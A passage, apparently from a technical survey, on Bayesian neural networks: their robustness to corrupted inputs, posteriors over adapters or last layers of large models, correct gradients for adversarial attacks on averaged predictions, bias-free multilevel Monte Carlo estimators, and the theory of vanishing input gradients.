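where $w_{\parallel}$ is perpendicular to $v$. As with the corner-pixel weights, the posterior for $s$ under an independent Gaussian prior is just the prior, $\mathcal{N}(0,\alpha^2)$, while the MAP network has $s=0$. A test input that moves a distance $\delta$ along $v$ changes the neuron's input from $a$ to $a+\delta s$, and $s$ differs randomly between neurons and between posterior samples.

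Averaging over samples does not remove this noise, because the network is nonlinear. For example, when $a=0$, $\alpha=0.45$ and $\delta=3$, a rectified linear unit outputs $\max(0,\delta s)$. Its mean across the posterior is $\alpha\delta/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.54$, while the same unit in the MAP network outputs zero. Bayesian linear regression does not have this problem, because positive and negative values of $s$ cancel in a model that is linear in its weights.

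The distance $\delta$ can build up from small changes. If independent pixel noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ affects $k$ such directions, the input to each neuron gains noise with standard deviation $\alpha\sigma\sqrt{k}$. With $k=100$ and $\sigma=0.3$, this is 1.35, as in the example with one large movement. Noise corruptions break linear relations of this kind more readily than rotations or shifts do, and they were among the most damaging in the experiments.

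Convolutional layers reuse the same filter across the image, so no weight belongs only to a corner pixel. But if a linear relation holds in every small patch of every training image, the corresponding direction in the filter is unconstrained in the same way.

Izmailov and colleagues tested this explanation on an MNIST network. They projected its sampled first-layer weights onto the principal components of the training data, which are ordered by how much the data vary along them. For components with almost no variation, the sampled weights had nearly the same distribution as the prior, while the MAP weights were close to zero. Adding noise along the 50 components with the least variation degraded the Bayesian average's predictions but not the MAP network's. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 components with the most variation. This is stronger evidence than a correlation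 between corruption types and accuracy, because the noise targeted the directions where the theory predicts a difference.

Approximations that take less compute often look more robust on corrupted data, partly because they leave out the posterior's uncertainty about directions unseen in training. A deep ensemble averages approximate MAP solutions, each of which ignores those directions. SWAG builds its Gaussian from training iterates near a MAP solution, and Monte Carlo dropout modifies MAP training.

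A different prior can reduce the problem by giving the first-layer weights a covariance of $c\,\Sigma+\epsilon I$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs, $c$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is small. In a direction where the inputs never vary, the prior variance falls to $\epsilon$, so sampled weights stay close to zero along that direction. With this prior, Bayesian networks became competitive with deep ensembles in two of the main experiments, a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10. The prior made little difference for a convolutional network on MNIST, and the Bayesian average still did worse than MAP on CIFAR-10 images with changed contrast.

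Cooling the posterior helps less consistently. The HMC study found that cooling could significantly improve robustness to noise. In the later tests, a temperature of 0.01 improved results under some noise corruptions but worsened them on MNIST images with altered brightness or added stripes, and it had little effect on average.

### Posteriors over parts of large models

Full HMC is still a research tool for small networks, while stochastic-gradient samplers now handle image models with tens of millions of parameters. Sommer and Rügamer concede that most practitioners cannot feasibly sample every weight in a language model with billions of parameters, and recommend freezing most of a pretrained model and sampling the rest.

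Low-rank adapters are a natural way to restrict the posterior to a small set of weights. An adapter leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices, $W=W_0+BA$. The posterior covers only $A$ and $B$. A 4,096 by 4,096 $W_0$ has about 16.8 million entries, whereas a rank-8 adapter has 65,536. If the model acts as a classifier, averaging its label probabilities over adapter samples gives the posterior predictive of the restricted model.

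Restricting the posterior to the last layer predates *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks* (2015), which cites several earlier examples. The frozen layers turn an input into a feature vector $\phi(x)$, and the sampled layer computes the logits from it. Sampling or a Laplace approximation then takes far less compute, because $\phi(x)$ needs only one pass through the large network however many last layers the engineer draws.

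However, the frozen weights contribute no uncertainty. If an unfamiliar input produces the same features as a familiar one, each sample of the last layer makes the same prediction for both. The unfamiliar input therefore gets no extra uncertainty, even if other values of the frozen weights would have distinguished the two. Adapters placed throughout the network can represent more disagreement between samples, but only what low-rank changes to the weights can produce.

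Sampling only some of the weights also makes storage manageable. At two bytes per weight, a hundred complete copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 would take 1.6 terabytes. *Position* lists an experiment that sampled 218 million of the model's weights, and a hundred samples of those would take about 44 gigabytes. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, SGHMC raised a score for detecting unfamiliar text from 0.80 to 0.95, where guessing scores 0.5. Prediction of English text became slightly worse, with the loss rising from 4.20 to 4.40.

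Sommer and Rügamer consider classification the clearest use for such posteriors, for example in automated triage and support for medical diagnosis. They say the practical benefit for open-ended writing is still unclear. Many continuations are acceptable there, so a spread of probabilities may reflect that variety rather than doubt about the weights. There is much less published evidence for large models than for CIFAR-10, and none of it includes an exact posterior to check the approximation against.

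### What a test of a "Bayesian" classifier measures

HMC and SGLD both aimed to sample the posterior of the same network given the same data. Their accuracies differed by only 0.3 percentage points on clean CIFAR-10 but by almost eight on the corrupted images, so an evaluator who looked only at clean accuracy would have judged them interchangeable. The choice of prior can matter as much on shifted inputs, as results with the covariance-based prior showed. On the ordinary IMDB test data, however, three quite different families of prior gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%.

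Measurements on a deployed Bayesian classifier, including its robust accuracy under attack, apply only to the prior, temperature, approximation and number of samples used. A network with Monte Carlo dropout may fail under an attack that the exact posterior predictive would withstand, and a deep ensemble may resist an attack because of properties that the exact posterior lacks. Even an HMC result depends on a finite set of weight samples from chains that nobody can prove have converged.

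## Which gradient does an attack on an averaged prediction need?

A Bayesian classifier picks its label from averaged probabilities, so an attacker needs the gradient of the loss of that average. Some published attacks have instead used the mean of the sampled networks' separate loss gradients. The two differ because cross-entropy loss takes a logarithm, and the logarithm of an average generally doesn't equal the average of the logarithms. They are easy to confuse because differentiation and averaging can be done in either order.

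### The loss of the average and the average loss

Let $p_s=p(y\mid x,\theta_s)$ be the probability that posterior sample $s$ gives to the true label, and let $\bar p$ be the mean of these probabilities over $S$ samples. The loss of the average is $-\log\bar p$, and its input gradient is

$$-\nabla_x\log\bar p=-\frac{\sum_s\nabla_x p_s}{\sum_s p_s}.$$

Since $\nabla_x p_s=p_s\nabla_x\log p_s$, this equals

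$$-\sum_{s}r_s\,\nabla_x\log p_s,\qquad r_s=\frac{p_s}{\sum_j p_j}.$$

The gradient of the average loss uses the same vectors but weights them equally:

$$-\frac1S\sum_{s}\nabla_x\log p_s.$$

Both gradients take one forward and one backward pass per sample, so the correct one requires no extra computation. To compute it, the programmer averages the softmax probabilities over the samples, takes the logarithm of the true label's average probability, and differentiates the result.

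The weights $r_s$ sum to one. Under Bayes' rule, adding the pair $(x,y)$ to the training set would change the weight of sample $s$ from $1/S$ to $r_s$. A network that already gives the true label a probability of 0.01 gets about a hundredth of the weight of one that gives it a probability near 1. This is reasonable for an attacker, because fooling the low-probability network further can lower the sum of the probabilities by at most 0.01.

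The average loss does nearly the opposite. With two classes, $\nabla_x\log p_s=(1-p_s)\nabla_x z_s$, where $z_s$ is the logit. The table gives the factor that multiplies each sample's logit gradient, omitting constants shared by all samples.

| Probability of the true label, $p_s$ | Average loss, $1-p_s$ | Loss of the average, $p_s(1-p_s)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
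| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The gradient of the networks' average loss gives the most weight to networks that are already fooled, whereas the gradient of the loss on their averaged prediction gives the most weight to undecided networks, whose probabilities change most when the input changes slightly.

If every sample gives the true label the same probability, then $r_s=1/S$ and the two gradients are identical. In general,

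$$\sum_s r_s\nabla_x\log p_s-\frac1S\sum_s\nabla_x\log p_s=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_s\big(p_s,\nabla_x\log p_s\big)}{\bar p},$$

where the covariance is taken across the posterior samples. An attack that starts from an input on which the samples agree can therefore begin in nearly the right direction and go wrong later, once it has fooled some networks but not others.

Feng and colleagues recommend attacking the loss of the average prediction, and call the mean of the gradients a weaker attack when the loss is convex. With a convex loss, the average loss can overstate the damage to the deployed classifier. But the case for attacking the loss of the average prediction doesn't depend on convexity. By definition, the input that maximises this loss within the budget raises it at least as much as an input that maximises any other objective. A single FGSM step has no such guarantee, because it follows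 a linear approximation.

### An example in which the two attacks move apart

Suppose the posterior gives equal weight to two logistic models with a single input. Model 1 gives the true label a probability of 0.9, and its logit has a slope of +2. Model 2 gives the true label a probability of 0.1, and its logit has a slope of −1. The average probability is 0.5, which is on the boundary between the classes.

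The log-probability gradients are $(1-0.9)\times2=0.2$ for model 1 and $(1-0.1)\times(-1)=-0.9$ for model 2. The gradient of the average loss is therefore

$$-\tfrac12(0.2-0.9)=+0.35.$$

For the loss of the average, the weights $r_s$ are 0.9 and 0.1, so the gradient is

$$-(0.9\times0.2-0.1\times0.9)=-0.09.$$

An attacker moves the input in the direction that increases the loss. The attack on the average loss therefore increases the input, while the attack on the loss of the average prediction decreases it. A step of 0.5 gives the following results.

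| Change in the input | Model 1 | Model 2 | Averaged probability | Average loss | Loss of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.768 | 0.155 | 0.461 | 1.06 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| +0.5 | 0.961 | 0.063 | 0.512 | 1.40 | 0.67 |

The average-loss attack meets its objective by raising the average loss from 1.20 to 1.40. It lowers model 2's probability for the true label but raises model 1's. The averaged probability of the true label rises to 0.512, so the classifier gives the right label. Only the step in the opposite direction produces an error.

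More steps or random restarts would not help. The gradient of the average loss is positive everywhere between −0.5 and +0.5, so PGD with that budget ends at +0.5 wherever it starts. An evaluator would count the input as robust even though a damaging perturbation exists within the budget.

Carbone and colleagues define the worst perturbation as the one that maximises the posterior mean of the loss, and their version of FGSM takes the sign of the summed loss gradients. This is an attack on the average loss, although they describe it as an attack on the predictive distribution. Their theorem on vanishing gradients also concerns the average loss, as does the later theory in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022).

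### Expectation over transformation

The practice of averaging over randomness at each attack step comes from a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). It began with a physical problem: a perturbation computed for one photograph often stops working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, drew random transformations $t$, such as rotations and added noise, at every step and maximised

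$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\log p(k\mid t(\tilde x))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[d(t(\tilde x),t(x))\big]$$

for a wrong label $k$ chosen in advance. Here $d$ measures how different the two images look, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and on average the classifier gave the chosen wrong label under 96.4% of random transformations. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an adversarial texture, which the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

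This objective averages log-probabilities, so it is an average loss. That suits the physical problem, because the classifier sees one view at a time and the attacker wants it to fail on every view. The objective is also fairly reliable against a Bayesian average if the attack has a target label. The mean of $\log p(k)$ is never larger than the logarithm of the mean of $p(k)$, so increasing it raises a lower bound on the quantity the attacker wants to increase. In the two-model example, the mean log-probability of the wrong class has a gradient of −0.85, which gives a step in the correct direction. An untargeted attack lowers the true label's probability instead, and the inequality gives no upper bound on that probability.

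Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, turned EOT against defences that rely on randomness. They optimised the expected output $\mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))]$, where $f$ gives class probabilities, and moved the gradient inside the expectation:

$$\nabla_x\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big].$$

Lowering the expected probability of the true label is equivalent to raising the loss of the average, because the logarithm is increasing. If random weights replace the random transformations, this becomes the rule Feng and colleagues recommend. The name EOT therefore covers both objectives, so reporting that an evaluation used "EOT" does not specify which gradient the attack followed.

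Two of the defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke show why it matters how many random samples an attack uses and whether it redraws them. Stochastic activation pruning switches off random units at test time, much as Monte Carlo dropout does. Its developers had tested it only with single-step attacks. An attack that summed the gradients from ten random passes at every step, and fixed a numerical instability, reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at $\varepsilon=0.031$. The other defence randomly resized and padded ImageNet photographs. When its developers attacked it using a small, fixed set of random patterns, accuracy was 32.8%, because the perturbations overfitted to that set. EOT over the full range of patterns reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

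If a Bayesian classifier stores $S$ sets of weights and uses all of them for every query, an attacker who has them can compute the exact gradient of the averaged prediction. If the classifier draws new weights for each query, the attacker also has to redraw them during the attack or risk overfitting to a particular draw. Feng and colleagues used ten posterior samples per attack step and found no need for more. They used a hundred to score the result.

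An attack's code can also use one gradient in place of the other. The EOT wrapper in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) averages predictions and gradients separately over random input transformations. If a programmer adapts that design to posterior samples and averages loss gradients, the attack will follow the gradient of the average loss, even though the code evaluates the averaged prediction.

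### Attacking the network at the posterior mean weights

Sampling at every step multiplies the cost of an attack. Däubener, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks*, proposed a cheaper substitute that they call MEAN. It sets every weight to its posterior mean and attacks the resulting point-estimate network:

$$\tilde x=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_xL(\mathbb{E}[\theta],x,y)\big).$$

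The attacker then submits $\tilde x$ to the original Bayesian classifier. This is in effect a transfer attack that uses a substitute network built from the target's own posterior.

They tested it on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images, using convolutional networks trained with mean-field variational inference. The networks' predictions were often so confident that the softmax saturated and the cross-entropy gradient became unusable, so they used a loss computed from the logits. They averaged 50 samples for the Bayesian prediction and repeated each experiment 20 times.

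MEAN was about as strong as FGSM with five posterior samples on MNIST and with seven on Fashion MNIST. On MNIST it took 88 milliseconds per batch, compared with 366 for FGSM with five samples. The paper's formula doesn't make clear whether the sampled attack averages losses or outputs, so MEAN's advantage over a sampled attack on the loss of the averaged output could be smaller.

The method did less well against PGD. It beat ten-step PGD with one posterior sample per step and matched PGD with two samples on Fashion MNIST, but PGD was otherwise stronger. Däubener and colleagues suggest that PGD approximates the average well even with one sample per step, because it draws a new sample each time. PGD on the mean-weight network overfitted to that network, so they used only FGSM with MEAN.

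Speed matters most to a defender who trains on adversarial examples and wants to compare many designs. Training an MNIST network took 134 seconds with MEAN, 592 seconds using PGD with five samples, and 1,067 seconds using PGD with ten. On Fashion MNIST, training took 336 seconds with MEAN and 3,549 seconds using PGD with ten samples. Only networks trained using PGD with five or ten samples were consistently more robust than those trained with MEAN.

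The approach depends on the mean weights forming a sensible network. They often do under mean-field variational inference, but may not for HMC chains or deep ensembles, whose samples can lie far apart. In the earlier example with two interchangeable hidden units, the mean weights are all zero, so the input gradient is also zero and a MEAN attack would leave the input unchanged. A failed MEAN attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, although a successful one is as damaging as any other. If a Bayesian classifier still appears robust, Feng and colleagues recommend attacking a fixed network with weights from the posterior as a further check, not as the main test.

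### Moving an expectation or the whole distribution

An attacker may have goals other than causing a wrong label, such as raising a predicted price or making a diagnosis less certain. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, derive gradients for two general objectives, which cover regression and classification.

One objective moves a chosen expectation towards a target $G^*$. The attacker picks a function $g(\tilde x,y)$ of the input and outcome and solves

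$$\min_{\|\tilde x-x\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|\mu(\tilde x)-G^*\big\|_2^2,\qquad \mu(\tilde x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\mid\tilde x,\mathcal D}\big[g(\tilde x,y)\big].$$

With $g=y$, the attack moves the predictive mean. In one of their experiments, $g$ is the value of a bottle of wine, and the attacker is a winery that misreports chemical measurements. The gradient is

$$2\,\big(\mu(\tilde x)-G^*\big)^{\top}\nabla_{\tilde x}\mu(\tilde x),$$

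where

$$\nabla_{\tilde x}\mu(\tilde x)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid\mathcal D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\mid\tilde x,\theta}\Big[\nabla_{\tilde x}g(\tilde x,y)+g(\tilde x,y)\,\nabla_{\tilde x}\log p(y\mid\tilde x,\theta)\Big].$$

The term with $\nabla_{\tilde x}g$ measures how the input changes the value of each outcome. The other term, which comes from writing $\nabla p$ as $p\,\nabla\log p$, measures how the input changes the probability of each outcome.

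This gradient is a product of two expectations, so the attacker can estimate it without bias by using separate samples for each. Arce and colleagues use one set of draws to estimate $\mu$ and an independent set to estimate $\nabla\mu$, multiply the results, take a gradient step, and project back into the budget. Using the same draws for both estimates would bias the product by their covariance.

The untargeted attack on a classifier is a special case. If $g$ is 1 for the true label and 0 otherwise, and $G^*=0$, then $\mu=\bar p$ and the gradient is $2\bar p\,\nabla\bar p$. Gradient descent then moves the input in the same direction as gradient ascent on the loss of the averaged prediction.

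The other objective moves the whole predictive distribution towards a target distribution $\pi_A$ chosen by the attacker:

$$\min_{\|\tilde x-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_A(y)\,\|\,p(y\mid\tilde x,\mathcal D)\big).$$

For example, a uniform target makes the classifier maximally unsure, and a target concentrated on one label makes it confident. The entropy of $\pi_A$ doesn't depend on $\tilde x$, so the attacker only has to minimise $-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_A}[\log p(y\mid\tilde x,\mathcal D)]$. The gradient is

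$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_A}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid\mathcal D}\big[\nabla_{\tilde x}p(y\mid\tilde x,\theta)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid\mathcal D}\big[p(y\mid\tilde x,\theta)\big]}\right].$$

If $\pi_A$ puts all its mass on one label, this is the gradient of the loss of the average for that label, with exact posterior expectations in place of the sums over $S$ samples. Both derivations require that the derivative can be moved inside the integrals.

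### Why a ratio of sample averages is biased

The obvious estimate of the KL gradient draws $M$ posterior samples and replaces both expectations in the ratio with sample averages. For a label $y$, this gives

$$g_M(y)=-\frac{\frac1M\sum_{m}\nabla_{\tilde x}p(y\mid\tilde x,\theta_m)}{\frac1M\sum_{m}p(y\mid\tilde x,\theta_m)}.$$

Each average is unbiased, but their ratio is not, because the expectation of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the expectations. Other nonlinear functions of estimated expectations can be biased for the same reason. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) proves that whenever the inner estimate can be wrong, there is some function for which the nested estimate is biased, however many outer samples are used. The proof uses a squared error, which is zero at the correct value and positive elsewhere, so errors in the inner estimate can only increase it.

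The two-model example shows how large the bias can be. With $M=1$, the ratio reduces to $-\nabla\log p_s$ for a single random model, and its expected value is the gradient of the average loss. As $M$ increases, the expected value moves towards the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction. Enumerating all draws gives the following values.

| Posterior samples $M$ | Expected value of the ratio | Bias |
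|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.350 | 0.440 |
| 2 | +0.130 | 0.220 |
| 4 | −0.011 | 0.079 |
| 8 | −0.063 | 0.027 |
| 16 | −0.079 | 0.011 |
| Limit | −0.090 | 0 |

With one or two samples, the ratio has the wrong sign on average, even though the attacker uses the right formula. This happens because some draws include only model 2, where the denominator is small and the ratio is +0.9.

For large $M$, the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/M$. Write $a=-\nabla_{\tilde x}p(y\mid\tilde x,\theta)$ and $b=p(y\mid\tilde x,\theta)$, with posterior means $A$ and $B$. A second-order expansion gives

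$$\mathbb{E}[g_M]-\frac AB\approx\frac1M\left(\frac{A\,\mathrm{Var}(b)}{B^3}-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)}{B^2}\right),$$

which is about $0.158/M$ in the example. *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (2026) gives the same $1/M$ rate for a different nested problem, estimating the probability that a conditional expectation exceeds a threshold.

### Removing the bias with multilevel Monte Carlo

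Arce and colleagues remove the bias with a technique from *Unbiased MLMC stochastic gradient-based optimization of Bayesian experimental designs* (2020). Let $M_\ell=M_0\,2^\ell$, so that each level $\ell$ uses twice as many samples as the one before. The exact gradient for a label is the limit of the expected ratio, and this limit can be written as a starting value plus an infinite series of corrections:

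$$\lim_{\ell\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[g_{M_\ell}]=\mathbb{E}[g_{M_0}]+\sum_{\ell=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\big[g_{M_\ell}-g_{M_{\ell-1}}\big].$$

In the example with $M_0=1$, the starting value is +0.350. The first four corrections are −0.220, −0.141, −0.052 and −0.016, which bring the sum to −0.079.

No attacker can compute infinitely many corrections, but a random choice of level avoids the need to. The attacker draws level $\ell$ with probability $\omega_\ell$, computes an estimate $\Delta_\ell$ of that term alone, and returns $\Delta_\ell/\omega_\ell$. Rare levels count for more when they occur, so the expectation is

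$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{\infty}\omega_\ell\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_\ell]}{\omega_\ell}=\sum_{\ell=0}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}[\Delta_\ell],$$

which is the exact gradient. In practice the attacker averages this over $R$ independently drawn levels.

Dividing by small probabilities could make the estimate very noisy, so the corrections must shrink quickly. The method therefore computes each correction from a single set of $M_\ell$ samples. It splits the set into halves $A$ and $B$, calculates the ratio on each half and on the full set, and takes

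$$\Delta_\ell=g_{M_\ell}-\tfrac12\big(g^A+g^B\big).$$

Each half contains $M_{\ell-1}$ samples, so the expectation is correct. Because the same draws appear on both sides, most of their random error cancels. If the ratio is smooth enough, only second-order errors remain, and the variance of $\Delta_\ell$ falls by about a factor of four per level while the computation doubles.

The probabilities $\omega_\ell\propto2^{-\tau\ell}$ balance noise against computation. The expected number of posterior samples per draw is finite only if $\tau>1$, and at the variance rate just described, the variance is finite only if $\tau<2$. The general rule in *When are Unbiased Monte Carlo Estimators More Preferable than Biased Ones?* (2024) then gives $\tau=1.5$, halfway between these limits. Arce and colleagues set $\tau$ heuristically. Their cost formula is

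$$R\,M_0\,\frac{1-2^{-\tau}}{1-2^{-(\tau-1)}},$$

which at $\tau=1.5$ is about $2.2\,M_0$ samples for each level drawn. The cost of an individual draw has no upper limit, however. About one draw in 180 uses level 5 or higher and needs at least $32M_0$ samples. Capping the level limits the cost but brings back a small bias.

Arce and colleagues checked both of their estimators on a Bayesian linear regression, where the exact gradient is available, and the estimates centred on the correct values. Their benchmark attack was a single step using the same estimators, so their experiments don't isolate how much removing the bias improves an attack. The guarantee assumes independent draws from the posterior, but successive HMC samples are correlated. Draws from an approximation $q$ give the gradient of the prediction under $q$.

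Many attacks on classifiers don't need the correction. When the classifier stores a fixed set of weights, the attacker can differentiate the finite average it outputs. When the attack concerns a single label, the denominator is positive and changes only the gradient's length, so the attacker can leave it out and follow $-\nabla\bar p$, which plain sample averages estimate without bias. In the two-model example, even single draws average −0.045, which has the correct sign. Sign-based attacks such as PGD still need several samples per step, because taking the sign of a noisy estimate introduces its own bias. The denominators matter most when the target distribution covers several labels and the classifier draws new weights for each query. Each label then has its own denominator, and errors in the denominators change the direction of the combined gradient.

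## Does averaging over the posterior make input gradients vanish?

When an attacker averages the input gradients of several networks, gradients that point in opposite directions cancel. Carbone and colleagues argued that for an idealised Bayesian network they cancel completely, so the mean loss gradient is zero at typical inputs even if each sampled network has a large gradient. Later work by the same group gave stronger support for part of the argument, and in experiments the averaged gradients become small. But a zero gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of an input, so the label can still change a short distance away.

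### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem concerns inputs on the data manifold $\mathcal M$, the set of inputs that the data distribution can produce. MNIST images have hundreds of pixels but vary in far fewer ways, such as slant and stroke thickness. If these images form a smooth surface in pixel space, changing a digit's slant moves along the surface, while brightening an always-black corner pixel moves off it. The theorem states that, for almost every $x$ on $\mathcal M$,

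$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid\mathcal D}\big[\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\big]=0.$$

This requires unlimited training data, so that the data determine the correct output everywhere on $\mathcal M$. The network must also be overparametrised, with enough hidden units to represent any function the proof needs, and fully trained, so that every network in the posterior has zero loss on $\mathcal M$. The sampled networks can then differ only off $\mathcal M$. Carbone and colleagues base the zero-loss condition on earlier proofs that gradient descent brings the loss of very wide networks to zero. Those proofs are about training, so applying them to posterior samples is a further assumption.

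The manifold must be smooth almost everywhere, which rules out a tangled set that passes arbitrarily close to every point in pixel space. The prior over the weights must be uninformative, such as a uniform distribution or a very wide Gaussian, so two networks that fit the data equally well have equal posterior density.

### Why the gradients would cancel

If the loss is zero everywhere on $\mathcal M$, it doesn't change as the input moves along $\mathcal M$, so any nonzero gradient must point off the manifold. If $\mathcal M$ filled a whole ball around $x$, no direction would lead off it and the gradient would be zero. Carbone and colleagues conclude that a fully trained network is vulnerable to gradient attacks only where the manifold has fewer dimensions than the input space. A lower-dimensional manifold doesn't guarantee vulnerability, since the loss may also be flat in the directions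 off it.

The rest of the proof pairs each network with one that has the opposite loss gradient at $x$. If a network's gradient there is $v$, pointing off the manifold, we can turn it into $-v$ by adding to the network's output a smooth function with a suitable slope at $x$. The added function is zero on $\mathcal M$ and outside a small ball around $x$, and the new function fits the training data equally well. Because the network is overparametrised, some weight setting computes the new function, and the uninformative prior gives that setting the same posterior density, so the two gradients cancel.

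However, the existence of an opposite network doesn't guarantee that the average is zero. Many weight settings can compute nearly the same function, and those with gradient $v$ may occupy more of weight space than those with gradient $-v$. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, a 2022 preprint published in a journal in 2025, acknowledges that each gradient value must have as much posterior mass as its opposite for the gradients to cancel, and describes the cancellation in the 2020 paper as a conjecture.

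The assumption of zero loss would also make averaging unnecessary. Cross-entropy is never negative, so an input with exactly zero loss is at a minimum, where each network's loss gradient is already zero if the loss is differentiable. Real softmax outputs never reach exactly 1, so the factor $1-p$ that scales each network's two-class loss gradient, where $p$ is the probability of the true label, is small but not zero. FGSM can still use a small gradient because it needs only the sign. Cancellation therefore matters when the networks agree on the manifold but some loss remains. In that case the theorem covers both the gradient of the average loss and the gradient of the loss of the average, which are equal wherever the networks agree.

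### The argument rebuilt with Gaussian processes

The later paper replaces the pairing argument with a calculation. It uses the known result that, when a network's weights have independent Gaussian priors with suitable scaling, the distribution over functions approaches a Gaussian process as the hidden layers widen. In a Gaussian process, the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and a kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$.

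After training on inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the posterior mean of the function has the form

$$m(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i),$$

where the coefficients $\alpha_i$ depend on the training data but not on $x$. Suppose the kernel depends only on the dot product, $k(x,x')=g(x\cdot x')$, and the data lie in a linear subspace. For a unit vector $v$ perpendicular to that subspace,

$$v\cdot\nabla m(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\,g'(x\cdot x_i)\,(v\cdot x_i)=0,$$

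because $v\cdot x_i=0$ for every training input. The kernel of a wide, fully connected network also depends on the length of $x$. This adds a term proportional to $v\cdot x$, which is zero for any $x$ in the subspace. The posterior for classification is no longer Gaussian, but its mean has the same form, so the result still holds.

| | 2020 theorem | 2022 theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Unlimited | Any amount |
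| Network | Overparametrised and fully trained | Infinitely wide |
| Prior | Uninformative | Independent Gaussians |
| Manifold | Smooth almost everywhere | Linear subspace |
| Quantity with zero mean | Gradient of the loss | Off-manifold gradient of the output |

The new assumptions are easier to state and partly easier to satisfy, but a linear subspace is a much stronger requirement than a smooth manifold. The always-black corners of MNIST images satisfy it because no training image varies in those directions, but curved changes such as rotation don't. The paper suggests that cancellation may hold approximately on a curved manifold if only nearby training points affect the prediction, but it doesn't prove this. With limited data, the gradient along the manifold can also remain large.

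For data in a linear subspace, a reflection gives the missing pairing. As in the discussion of corrupted images, each first-layer weight vector is split into $w_{\parallel}+s\,v$, and the reflection reverses the sign of $s$ in every neuron. The network's outputs on the subspace don't change, so its likelihood stays the same. An independent Gaussian prior with equal variances gives the reflected weights the same density, and the reflection preserves volume in weight space. The off-manifold gradient changes sign, so its exact posterior mean is zero at any width, for both the output and the loss, provided the mean exists.

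The result applies only to the mean of the off-manifold gradient. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* notes that its variance generally stays above zero, so individual networks can still be highly sensitive to perturbations.

### How small the measured gradients were

Carbone and colleagues tested how network width and training set size affect the mean loss gradient on half-moons, a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents. They trained networks with 32 to 512 hidden neurons per layer on 5,000 to 15,000 points, drew 250 posterior samples with HMC, and kept the models with test accuracy above 80%. At 100 test points, the mean gradient shrank as the networks and training sets grew. This fits the theorem, but growing confidence would have a similar effect, because the factor $1-p$ shrinks each network's loss gradient even if the gradients don't cancel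 across networks. Comparing the averaged gradient with the typical size of a single network's gradient would separate the two explanations.

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they measured how the average gradient changed as they added posterior samples. The HMC networks had two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and were about 95% accurate on MNIST and 89% on Fashion-MNIST. The networks trained with variational inference reached 95% and 92%. For each dataset, they plotted all 784 components of the loss gradient for 1,000 test images. Single networks had clearly nonzero gradients, but with 100 samples the averaged components clustered around zero. The HMC gradients shrank faster than the variational ones, and in the later paper's measurements on 250 images they also ended up smaller.

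Some of this decline would occur whatever the true mean was. If a gradient component has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ across independent samples, the typical size of an average over $n$ samples is

$$\sqrt{\mu^2+\frac{s^2}{n}}.$$

With $\mu=0.05$ and $s=1$, this falls from 1.00 for a single network to 0.11 for 100 samples. With $\mu=0$ it falls to 0.10, which would look almost the same on a plot. But when $\mu=0.05$, an attacker who averaged 10,000 samples could recover the sign of the mean with little error, and FGSM uses only the sign. The measurements therefore show that the mean is small compared with the spread across networks, but not that it is zero.

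The quality of the samples is also uncertain. The MNIST sampler took ten steps of size 0.002 per sample, for a trajectory length of 0.02. Trajectories in the large HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues were about 35 times as long. The right length depends on the prior and the network, but trajectories this short may explore only a small part of the posterior.

*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* includes a test in which the manifold is known. The inputs lie on the line $x_1=x_2$ in a plane, and the network learns the curve $0.2x_1^2-x_1$. The table gives the average size of the gradient's component perpendicular to the line at 70 points, for networks with one hidden layer. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise assumed in the likelihood, and the SGD column is for a single ordinary network.

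| Hidden neurons | HMC, $\sigma=0.4$ | HMC, $\sigma=0.25$ | HMC, $\sigma=0.1$ | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.056 | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0.434 |
| 64 | 0.061 | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.261 |
| 512 | 0.013 | 0.036 | 0.048 | 0.123 |

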